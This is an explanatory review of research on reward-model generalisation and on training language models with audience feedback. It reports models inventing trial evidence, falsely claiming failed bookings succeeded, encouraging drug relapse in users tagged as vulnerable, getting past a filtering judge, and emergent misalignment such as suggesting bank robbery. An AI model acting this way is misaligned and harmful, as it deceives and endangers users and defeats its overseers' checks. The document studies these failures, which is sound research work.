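An explicit reward model turns a prompt and reply into a list of numbers, the hidden representation h, and takes a weighted sum of them as the score. Suppose that it learns from one pair, whose preferred reply has the representation h⁺ and whose rejected reply has h⁻. If the network that produces the representations stays fixed, the score of some other reply, with representation h′, changes by

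η · g · h′ · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where η is the size of the training step and g is larger the more wrongly the model had ranked the pair. The dots between the lists of numbers stand for their inner product, a measure of how well they line up. The new reply gains if its representation lines up better with the preferred reply than with the rejected one. Its exact words don't matter, and because representations tend to encode meaning, a paraphrase usually gains too.

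In an implicit reward model, the score is a ratio of probabilities for particular words. Making one wording more likely takes probability away from other wordings, including synonyms. A training step that raises the score of "I agree" can therefore lower the score of "that's my view as well".

To test this, Razin and colleagues asked models whether they agreed with various statements. They trained both kinds of reward model to score four agreeing replies above four disagreeing ones, and both did so perfectly. On paraphrases of the eight replies, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, while the accuracy of the implicit ones fell to about 2%, which means they ranked almost every pair backwards.

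The researchers also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model performs poorly because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models identified 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but could not produce any valid routes.

They ran larger tests on six language models with between one and eight billion parameters. The averages are:

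| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics pairs | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

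Explicit models keep their advantage over implicit models when the wording changes, but not when the domain changes from chat to mathematics and code. This fits Lin and colleagues' findings, since their unfamiliar datasets were mostly conversation, web answers and summaries in ordinary English. Razin and colleagues do not establish why implicit models can do better across domains. The implicit models' improvement from 64.6% to 72.0% doesn't mean that unfamiliar text helps them, because the test sets differ in difficulty.

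The last row of the table matters most for a developer who relies on held-out accuracy. It shows that reward models that made almost no mistakes in mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code. Part of the drop in accuracy may be due to a preference shift, since a good conversational reply needs more than a correct answer. Still, the result gives less reason to expect that a reward model trained to recognise correctness in one subject will recognise quality in others.

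### Results by domain in recent benchmarks

Developers often choose a reward model by its average on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs covering chat, reasoning and safety. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, asked what this average says about social questions, which the benchmark covers only thinly. They converted existing datasets into pairs and ran 27 models on them. For five strong open models, the accuracies were:

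| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral norms | Ethical judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0% | 88.3% | 89.8% | 70.3% |
| Skywork-8B | 92.8% | 92.2% | 91.3% | 71.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 90.5% | 84.8% | 89.8% | 73.8% |
| InternLM2-7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 88.0% | 75.1% |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 83.2% | 84.0% | 95.1% | 72.1% |

All five reward models score far above chance, but their ranking changes from column to column. The model with the highest benchmark score isn't the best in any of the three social domains, and it is the worst in ethical judgement. Eurus-RM-7B, which has the lowest benchmark score, is the best at telling which of two actions respects an unstated social norm.

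Averages can also hide bias. The StereoSet dataset offers a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same sentence. Skywork-8B scored the stereotypical one higher in about 64% of pairs for gender and about 43% for race. Leanings in opposite directions almost cancelled out, so the figure for all pairs was about 51%, which looks neutral.

For the 24 models with published RewardBench scores, Ghazaryan and Dönmez calculated rank correlations, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The benchmark score had a correlation of 0.80 with average accuracy on safety, morals and ethics, and 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes. Its correlation with avoiding gender stereotypes was −0.37, which was not statistically significant. The correlation for race disappeared within families of related models, so it may reflect the developers' choice of base model more than benchmark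 quality.

Small changes in how the researchers posed the task could matter more than the choice of model. InternLM2-7B scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotypical one in 56% of pairs. This fell to about 13% after they added an instruction to continue the text. On one set of everyday moral judgements, INF-ORM-70B rose from 39.4% to 99.6% when the researchers spelled out in the prompt what they wanted. The OpenAssistant model's scores had seemed to depend very little on its prompts, so sensitivity to the prompt evidently varies a lot between models and tasks. Researchers who test only one format can't tell whether a poor result in a new domain mainly reflects an unfamiliar format or a lack of moral or medical judgement.

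Some newer reward models write a critique before they give a score. In their survey, Liu and colleagues report that these generative reward models usually transfer better to new domains than models that output only a number. In one comparison, where mathematics was the familiar subject, two reward models with the same base model each picked one of 32 answers to each physics question. The generative model's picks were right about 73% of the time and the number-only model's about 64%. However, the generative model also led by about seven points on a familiar mathematics test, so much of its lead in physics may come from greater accuracy in general rather than better transfer. Writing the critiques also makes each score take more time and computation.

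### Rewards learned from Reddit votes

These reward models were mostly trained on judgements by annotators or other language models. Votes on social media are closer to engagement data. An early example of their use is *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which trained preference models on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes before fine-tuning them on other comparisons. A Stack Exchange answer's score was log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded, plus one if the asker accepted it. An accepted answer therefore scored 4 with seven upvotes and 11 with 1,023.

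The best-known public collection is Stanford Human Preferences, from 2022. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes it as about 385,000 comparisons between comments from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. As in *ComPO*, preferences are inferred from votes and posting times. People wrote all the comments, so a reward model trained on them faces a response shift as soon as it scores a chatbot's replies. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the data cover only helpfulness, not harmlessness.

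Upvotes are hard to predict even for people. Clymer and colleagues used comparisons from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where users try to change each other's opinions, as one of their test domains. An undergraduate who checked a sample agreed with the votes only 61% of the time, compared with an average of about 94% across seven datasets. A reward model that scores 60% on these comparisons may have transferred about as well as could be expected.

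Forums also differ in what their users prefer. *ComPO* trained reward models on community votes with and without the forum's name. Including the name raised overall accuracy, and even where that gain was minimal, accuracy rose in most forums.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) learns a reward for writing quality from preferences in r/askvet, a forum about animal health, and tests it against preferences in r/askphilosophy. The reward is a weighted sum of scores for sentiment, readability and relevance to the post. None of these scores reflects whether the veterinary advice is right, so even perfect transfer would show only that the two audiences like similar prose.

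A reward model trained on human writing can make new errors when it scores machine writing. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (2023) examined one trained only on Stack Exchange upvotes. The model gave lower scores to answers that a language model had written from relevant evidence than to irrelevant answers taken from related questions. Its training data contained popular and unpopular answers but did little to train it to reward the use of evidence.

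In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) trained policies on a Reddit reward. Karma is Reddit's name for the points a comment gains or loses through votes. They trained their reward model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama, on about 400,000 comments from 14,000 communities. It uses the post, the parent comment and neighbouring replies to predict whether a comment will earn at least 40% of its parent's score. It was right on 70.8% of held-out Reddit comments.

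The researchers then used the reward model's output as the reward for training six language models from the Falcon, Llama and Pythia families. In one condition, the language models trained on ordinary chat prompts from the UltraChat dataset, so the reward model scored a kind of text it had not been trained on. In the other, they trained on Reddit conversations. After training, the researchers tested the language models on standard benchmarks, none of which measured karma.

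Training on the chat prompts improved sentiment classification in five of the six models and lowered toxicity in five. It improved humour recognition in all six, but every humour score, before and after training, was between 0.49 and 0.54 on a yes/no test where guessing would score about 0.5. Sycophancy fell in five of the six, but the change wasn't statistically significant, and the three Pythia models had started near zero.

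Truthfulness moved the other way. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on the scale that Scott and Roberts use, higher is better:

| Policy | Before training | After training on chat prompts | After training on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama 8B | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
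| Pythia 1B | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

All six models became less truthful after training with chat prompts. Their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of factual knowledge, fell by at most one percentage point, so general forgetting is an unlikely cause. Scott and Roberts conclude that the karma reward itself conflicts with accuracy, since these models never saw Reddit text during this training. They describe the decline as consistent across all conditions, but their table shows that the three Pythia models became more truthful after training on Reddit.

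Two explanations fit the decline in truthfulness with chat prompts. Reddit users may favour catchy claims over accurate ones when they vote, in which case the reward model accurately applied their preferences to chat. Or the reward model may have misjudged chat replies because they don't look like Reddit comments. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no Reddit users voted on the chat replies. It also didn't include a run with an unrelated reward, which would show how much this kind of training reduces truthfulness regardless of what it rewards.

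Scott and Roberts also trained a second reward model, whose input included the forum's name and the time of posting. It predicted karma better, as expected from *ComPO*. It scored a randomly chosen successful comment above an unsuccessful one 77% of the time, compared with 75% for the first model. But when they used it to train Falcon 1B, toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, and sycophancy rose too. The first reward model had lowered toxicity to 0.041. Ordinary chat has no forum or posting time, so a reward that depends on them has less information to use there. This evidence is weak, because they tested only two small policies, and in the other, Pythia 1B, toxicity and sycophancy were lower with the second reward model.

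### What a fixed set of pairs leaves out

In nearly all these tests, the reward model scores replies taken from other sources, whereas in training it scores replies written by the policy, which shifts towards whatever scores highest. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model used to train a policy has to generalise well in the worst case, while their benchmark measures average performance.

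A test can miss rare errors that appear during training. Suppose one reply in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model badly overrates. A test with 2,000 pairs, about the size of StereoSet, contains 4,000 replies, and there is a 67% chance that none of them has the flaw. A training run with 100,000 examples, about as many as in KARMA, would produce the flaw around ten times even if the policy never changed. Each high reward would make the flaw more likely to appear again.

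Accuracy also measures only which reply scored higher, while policy training is affected by the size of the gap between scores. Among the chat-trained reward models that Razin and colleagues tested on mathematics and code, the explicit models were less accurate than the implicit ones but had larger gaps (0.81 against 0.73 on a common scale). Larger gaps give policy training a clearer signal, but when the reward model ranks two replies in the wrong order, they also push the policy more strongly in the wrong direction.

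Liu and colleagues recommend testing a reward model in its intended use, for example by measuring the quality of the answers it selects or of the policy it trains. A developer can also retest the reward model as the policy changes, as Meta did by checking accuracy on later batches of data, but each retest needs new labels.

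## Experiments that train models to win over an audience

Researchers train a language model on an audience's reactions, then compare its writing from before and after training to see what it learned. In most of these experiments, the audience is another language model.

### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to prosecute criminal cases. They used records of trials held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's Central Criminal Court. Each case has a fixed list of evidence, so a checker can compare the prosecutor's factual claims with it. In an open debate, it is much harder to tell an invented fact from one the model learned in pretraining.

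The policies were small open models, mainly versions of Qwen3 with four and eight billion parameters. The prosecutor makes three speeches. After each one, a larger Qwen model in the role of juror states its probability that the defendant is guilty. The reward is

μ₃ − μ₀ + 0.1 · f

where μ₀ is the juror's starting belief, μ₃ is its belief after the third speech, and f is a score for following the required format. The prompt includes a request for honesty, but nothing in the reward depends on it.

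Wei and colleagues trained the models for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on another 100. A neutral juror's belief starts at 0.5 and a stubborn juror's at 0.1. Against the stubborn juror, training raised the average gain in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one, close to the maximum of 0.9. Fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six. After training, the smaller model fabricated claims in nearly every game against the stubborn juror, and in 73% of games when it trained against the neutral one.

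In one case, two men were charged with stealing a bag of clothes from a sailor. After training, the smaller model told the juror about a handwritten note found in a back room, which it treated as a confession, and about surveillance video from a public house. Neither appears in the evidence, and the records end in 1913, before surveillance video existed.

The researchers also looked for 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned. Four of these distort the facts, through false information, misrepresentation, false promises or rumours. The other seven are coercive and include threats, impersonating an authority and "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what to believe. The labels don't always match ordinary usage. Telling the juror that the evidence pushes the probability of guilt above 90% counts as coercion, while time pressure and appeals to guilt or fear are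 on the acceptable list. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%, a much smaller increase than in fabricated claims.

Wei and colleagues collected 8,800 games under several kinds of prompt and correlated the use of each strategy with the juror's final belief, to see which strategies earned reward. They first subtracted the effects of the case and the prompt, since some cases are easier to win and some prompts produce more persuasive speeches. Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the strongest positive correlations. But logical argument also correlated with higher belief, as did anchoring, the use of an early piece of information as a reference point. Honest persuasion could therefore earn reward too, and the researchers suggest that training favours whichever effective strategies are easiest to discover. These are only correlations,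 so something that accompanies false claims, such as a confident tone, might be what sways the juror.

The same Qwen model that played the juror also labelled the strategies and counted the fabrications. Doctoral students reviewed its verdicts on 30 games and agreed with 95% of them. However, those games came from the original models and from models trained with a penalty for misaligned strategies, not from the models trained purely to persuade. The students also reviewed only yes/no verdicts, not counts. Examples like the surveillance video leave little doubt that the trained models invent evidence, but the figure of six fabrications per game comes only from the Qwen judge.

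### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

Harms were much rarer after lighter training on less adversarial tasks. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two eight-billion-parameter models, one from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.1. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. They were instructed to stay faithful to the source.

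For each item, the model writes two versions, and 20 simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini, choose between them. In rejection fine-tuning, the model trains on the version that the majority preferred. In a variant called text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments on both versions. El and Zou then had GPT-4o look for harmful content in the models' output on 1,024 new items per task. It flagged these shares:

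| Flagged content | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
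| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

El and Zou report in their abstract that disinformation on social media increased by 188.6%. That figure is for Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. After the same training, Llama's rate fell by 28.9%, though it remained higher than Qwen's. The 16.3% increase in the promotion of harmful behaviour, also reported in the abstract, amounts to about three more posts.

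GPT-4o labeled a post as disinformation only if it contained a number or quantitative claim that was missing from the source. One trained model's post counted because it raised the death toll of a bombing in Pakistan from 78 to 80, but an invented quotation without a number would not count. Human labels matched GPT-4o's on 88 of 100 examples. That sample had equal numbers of positive and negative cases, so it gives little idea of how many harmful texts GPT-4o missed among the roughly 98% of Qwen's original posts that it did not flag.

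The gains in the abstract are also easy to misread. A "6.3%" increase in sales means that the audience chose the trained model's pitch over the original model's 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points above an even split. El and Zou pair this gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different ways of training Llama. Rejection fine-tuning produced the 6.3-point gain and a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while text feedback produced a 5.9-point gain and the 14.0% rise.

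The election figures come from two models. The gain of 4.9 points in vote share is from Llama after text feedback, which also increased disinformation by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%. The accompanying increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points in vote share. All the social media figures come from Qwen after text feedback.

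When the results are matched correctly, most still show gains and harms rising together, but not in a fixed ratio. Rejection fine-tuning barely changed how often Qwen's sales pitches won (a gain of 0.08 points), yet it raised misrepresentation from 0.91% to 1.43%. Llama's social media posts, however, won more often and contained less disinformation.

### Simulated audiences and human ones

One objection to these experiments is that their audiences are unlike people. Wei and colleagues told their juror that the prosecutor might hold some evidence back, but that whatever it revealed was true. A juror that follows these instructions has to accept an invented confession. The training therefore rewarded the models for exploiting a weakness that the researchers had written into the audience. A human juror might well have questioned the claim that a Victorian pub had a camera. When Wei and colleagues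 replaced the stubborn juror with a DeepSeek model, the pattern was similar, so the results don't depend on the quirks of one Qwen model.

The experiment is more informative about audiences who can't check what they hear, such as the user who asks about warfarin, but it doesn't show how often real users would reward a made-up answer stated confidently.

El and Zou's audience consisted of characters from a dialogue dataset, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. They repeated the experiment with an audience defined by random combinations of age, sex, education, income and place of residence. The trained models won slightly more often on average than before. On average, populism rose by 19.3% and misrepresentation by 18.0%, election disinformation didn't change, and unsafe encouragement fell by 5.7%. GPT-4o-mini simulated both audiences, so changing the description of the audience was enough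 to change which harms appeared.

El and Zou also showed 49 pairs of sales pitches to people recruited online. Each pair contained one pitch from the original Llama model and one from the version trained with text feedback. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. El and Zou calculate that a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 times. However, their calculation treats all 925 choices as independent. The choices came from 38 people, each of whom judged about half of the pairs, so the true uncertainty is larger.

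The result supports the claim that a model can learn from simulated buyers how to appeal to real ones. It is much weaker evidence about deception, because at the rate in the table, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would have contained anything that GPT-4o considered misrepresentation. The participants also said which description would make them more likely to buy without spending any money or finding out whether the description was accurate. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to punish fabrications, which could reduce the incentive to produce them. They argue that this objection will matter less if people start shopping through AI agents, because simulated buyers would then closely resemble the actual ones.

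Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, collected tweets by companies and matched them into about 1.6 million pairs. The tweets in each pair came from the same account within 45 days of each other and had similar meanings but very different numbers of likes. This matching makes it more likely that the wording or the picture, rather than the company's fame, explains the difference. The researchers used the tweets to fine-tune Vicuna, an older open model with 13 billion parameters, to predict likes, write a tweet for a given number of likes, and turn weak tweets into stronger ones.

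Nobody posted the rewritten tweets, so there were no real likes to count. Singh and colleagues trained another model, the Oracle, on both their training and test data, and used it as the judge. When shown two real tweets, the Oracle picked the more popular one only about 81% of the time, even though its training had included the test data. The rewritten tweets are a response shift for the Oracle, so its accuracy on them could be lower.

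The researchers ranked the models with Elo ratings, a chess system that uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, in which a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning. Their best model averaged 1,304 points, compared with 1,251 for GPT-4o and 877 for Vicuna before the training. At those ratings, the trained model would beat GPT-4o in about 58% of comparisons. But the trained model and the Oracle learned from the same tweets by similar methods, so the Oracle may share the model's misjudgements and favour its style.

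Human experts may not be better judges of what other people like. Singh and colleagues compared marketers' budgets with performance for more than 1,000 advertisements from a large company and found correlations from 0.04 to 0.21. Budgets are only a rough guide to what marketers expect, but the result gives little reason to think that an expert panel could replace a live test.

### Learning to treat vulnerable users differently

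Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied conditions closer to those of an engagement-trained chatbot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which had already had its ordinary safety training. The conversations covered therapy-style talk, ticket bookings, advice about risky actions, and politics.

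Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treat the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They train the model on both groups, generate new conversations with it, and repeat. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation, uses individual examples labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need two replies to the same message.

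When every simulated user rewarded harmful replies, the model learned to produce them within a few rounds. In the booking task, where the tool always fails and the user can't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

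Users are unlikely to all reward such replies, particularly in therapy-style conversations, so Williams and colleagues divided the users in these conversations into two groups. Vulnerable users rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged their harmful plans, and the chatbot received notes describing them as gullible or dependent on it. The other users preferred sound advice, and the notes described them as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in their conversations while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

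A simple calculation shows why so few users can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable, and encouraging a harmful plan raises their ratings by 2 points but lowers everyone else's by 2. A model that can't tell the groups apart loses 1.92 points per user on average by encouraging everyone (0.02 × 2 − 0.98 × 2). A model that can tell them apart gains 0.04 points per user on average by encouraging only the vulnerable users (0.02 × 2), because it loses no points with the others.

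In one demonstration, Williams and colleagues gave a model trained with 10% vulnerable users the same message twice, with different notes about the sender. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of losing his job. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot, it told him to take a small dose. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it praised his progress and argued against a relapse.

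To check whether labelling users as gullible made the model's task too easy, the researchers ran a follow-up experiment with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users. They replaced the label with an arbitrary description, so that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour slightly faster, possibly because the word "gullible" had made it more careful at first. When the researchers removed every difference from the users' profiles and opening messages, leaving only the rest of the conversation as a clue, the trained model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

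Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated feedback doesn't represent users in general, and argue that it only has to be plausible for a small minority. This reasonably answers the objection that few people behave this way, but it doesn't show that those few would leave feedback often enough for a model to learn from it. If 0.1% of messages receive a heart, as on Meta's assistant, and vulnerable users make up 2% of users and are no more active than the rest, a million messages would yield about 20 hearts from them.

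### Whether the models recognise their own falsehoods

A model that tells a juror about a non-existent confession may be able to recognize that the claim is unsupported, or it may have lost track of the evidence. Wei and colleagues call the first deception and the second hallucination. To tell the two apart, they collected fabricated claims from different stages of training and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once on its own and once in the middle of the trial, just before the prosecutor had made the claim.

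The models became worse at spotting fabrications as training went on, even though the fabrications became easier to spot. At every stage, they accepted more of the false claims during the trial than outside it. The models therefore seem to fabricate partly because they fail to recognise that the claims are false. A model that has become worse at judging evidence could also make more errors in tasks that don't involve persuasion.

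Williams and colleagues looked for signs of planning by having a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Its reasoning about the man recovering from methamphetamine addiction also included the aim "to validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". This may be evidence of intent to manipulate, though the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced the reply. Their prompt had also repeatedly pressed the model to explain its motives.

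Wei and colleagues added training on recognising fabrication to the persuasion task. The models became almost perfect at identifying fabricated claims, yet they used about as many misaligned strategies as before. This suggests that models don't fabricate mainly because they fail to recognise fabrication.

### Penalties, filters and safety data

Wei and colleagues also tried telling the prosecutor which strategies were allowed and which were forbidden. Before any persuasion training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the smaller model and 13.8% for the larger one. Fine-tuning the models on clean speeches reduced the number further. But once training rewarded the models only for changing the juror's mind, they returned to the forbidden strategies, sometimes after correctly identifying them as forbidden in their reasoning.

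Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. The new reward subtracts 0.3 for every misaligned strategy that the LLM judge finds in a game. Against a stubborn juror, such a strategy then increases the expected reward only if it raises the probability of conviction by more than 30 percentage points. After 200 steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by about 56% in both models. The models were less persuasive than those trained without the penalty, but more persuasive than before training. The best compromise came from starting with clean speeches written by the stronger GPT-5.4-mini. With this approach, the smaller model used 72.1% fewer misaligned strategies and the larger one 60.5% fewer, and the gains in persuasion were bigger.

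Coercive strategies fell more than distortions of the facts. This may be partly because the penalty counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that has invented one piece of evidence can invent five more without increasing the penalty.

The same judge applied the penalty and measured the results, so some of the improvement could come from misaligned wording that the judge doesn't detect. The doctoral students' review is more reassuring on this point, because half of the checkpoints it covered were trained with the penalty.

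Williams and colleagues observed a model that learned to get past a judge. They used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead. The judge was worse at catching this, even though it could see the failed tool calls and had been told that users couldn't. The filter did reduce harm in several other tasks. Mixing in ordinary safety data was less effective in the therapy-style conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training examples.

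### Behaviour outside the training task

El and Zou tested each model on new products, candidates or articles, but only within the task it was trained on. Their results show what the training rewarded, but not whether habits learned from one audience carry over to other settings, such as how a model trained to sell electronics would answer a medical question.

Singh and colleagues tested their Twitter-trained model on other kinds of text and concluded that its persuasive ability transferred well. Most of these tests, however, measured how well it predicted reactions. It estimated whether each of 2,187 marketing blog posts had drawn few, some or many readers, and how long those readers had stayed. It also predicted whether users had liked AI-written captions and whether debate arguments had changed readers' opinions. Singh and colleagues report that it matched or beat GPT-4 on such tasks.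 Like the tests of reward models, these results are useful evidence about how a learned model of engagement handles a new domain, but they don't show that the model writes more persuasively there.

One of Singh and colleagues' transfer tasks did involve writing, but only tweets. The model had to adapt a tweet from one account for the audience of another. GPT-4o scored 1,241 points with the Oracle on this task, ahead of the best Twitter-trained version at 1,185, although the latter ranked higher overall. The transfer tasks also measured engagement and resemblance to successful tweets, so the results don't show whether a habit such as exaggeration carried over.

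Wei and colleagues tested directly for fabrication by giving their trained prosecutors two new roles without further training. In House Showing, the model is a seller trying to persuade a buyer to view a house. The house has up to five listed features, such as a garage or a quiet location, and the 211 games cover every combination with at least one true selling point. In Nutrition Advice, the model is a nutritionist trying to persuade a patient to adopt habits that will give her more energy. Its 28 games use different subsets of the same five claims, some true and some false, so they are more like variations on one conversation than 28 separate tests.

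After the courtroom training, both models made substantially more fabricated claims in the new roles than before it, and the larger model made more than twice as many. Neither houses nor diets had appeared in the training, so this is carry-over in the sense used here, and it extended to a kind of health advice. The benefits of the penalty also carried over, and it again reduced coercion more than distortion. But both new settings are still persuasion games, in which the model has a goal, a listener to convince and a set of facts to work from, so the results don't show that the model would invent facts when simply asked a question.

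Williams and colleagues also found that harmful habits carried over to new topics within a task, and sometimes to a different task. For example, the model that had learned to play down the dangers of risky actions also lied consistently about failed bookings. Although these two tasks differ more than the courtroom and the house viewing do, the simulated users in both rewarded replies that concealed bad news.

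They then tested the trained models on standard benchmarks. Two measured sycophancy by checking whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question after the user suggests one, and whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user says they like it. A third measured how often the model completes a sentence in a toxic way. Even when all the simulated users had rewarded harmful replies, the scores often barely changed. The therapy model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. Models trained with added safety data sometimes scored better than the original, but they still behaved harmfully in therapy-style conversations.

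These scores are partly good news, because they suggest that encouraging a user's drug habit didn't make the model noticeably more agreeable about quiz answers or poems. But a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have missed the problem. The benchmark questions contained no vulnerable users or harmful plans to approve, and the 2% model had learned to behave well when neither was present.

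## Experiments on how far a trained habit spreads to unrelated tasks

Williams and colleagues' therapy model barely showed its bad habits in unrelated tests. But other researchers found that models trained on one narrow kind of bad answer also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Few of these experiments involved rewarding a model for pleasing people, so their relevance to engagement training depends on how closely each one resembles that training.

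### Insecure code and bad car advice

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a paper on how chatbots describe their own inner states, reports that the rate of misaligned answers on unrelated tasks rose from zero to about 20% after training.

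Training data other than insecure code can also cause misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning on wrong answers produced misalignment in every field, and subtly wrong answers produced slightly more than obviously wrong ones. Fine-tuning on correct answers produced none. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asks for ten quick ways to make money. The original model suggests freelance work and selling valuables, while the model trained on wrong car advice suggests robbing a bank.

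Wang and colleagues measured misalignment with 44 prompts, including ten about health and four from vulnerable users. An answer counts as misaligned only if it shows malicious intent towards people or promotes something illegal or unethical. A soothing reply that leaves out the bleeding risk of ibuprofen would probably not count, so these scores are a poor measure of milder habits such as flattery.

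Fine-tuning of this kind differs greatly from engagement training, because the model copies finished answers and no audience judges them. Wang and colleagues came a little closer by using reinforcement learning on o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model wrote its own answers, and an automated grader rewarded the inaccurate ones. As with hearts, the model received only a score and no example to copy. It still became misaligned in many of the domains, and a version without safety training became more misaligned. But the grader rewarded answers for being inaccurate, whereas users reward an inaccurate answer only when it pleases them.

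### The persona explanation

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o's internal activity to find out why training it to give bad car advice could lead it to suggest robbing a bank. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations and often to a concept that people can recognise. The researchers trained the autoencoder on pretraining text because they hypothesised that the concepts that matter for generalisation form during pretraining.

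They then compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and picked out about 1,000 whose activity on the test prompts had risen. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model, replacing its activations h with

h + s · v

where v is the feature's direction and s is the strength of the intervention. A positive s adds the feature and a negative s takes it away. The researchers kept s small enough that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

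Ten features could both cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones. The most effective one, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as a war criminal and a fictional villain. On their account, training on wrong answers strengthens a bad character that the model learned in pretraining, and the model then behaves badly on other subjects too. This character works like the number *a* in the earlier toy policy, which raised affection in both companion and medical chats.

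Steering is much better evidence than a correlation that the feature causes misalignment, because adding a mere by-product to a well-behaved model should not have made it misaligned. The experiment doesn't show that the feature is the only cause, however. Removing it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. The written reasoning of o3-mini gives some separate support. After training on wrong answers, its reasoning sometimes described the model as a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT", whereas the original model's reasoning often mentioned its role as ChatGPT.

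The change is also easy to undo. OpenAI reports that training on 120 examples of secure code returned the model trained on insecure code to 0% misalignment. That is too few examples to teach the model much about programming, but plausibly enough to change which character it adopts.

### Dishonesty and satisfied users

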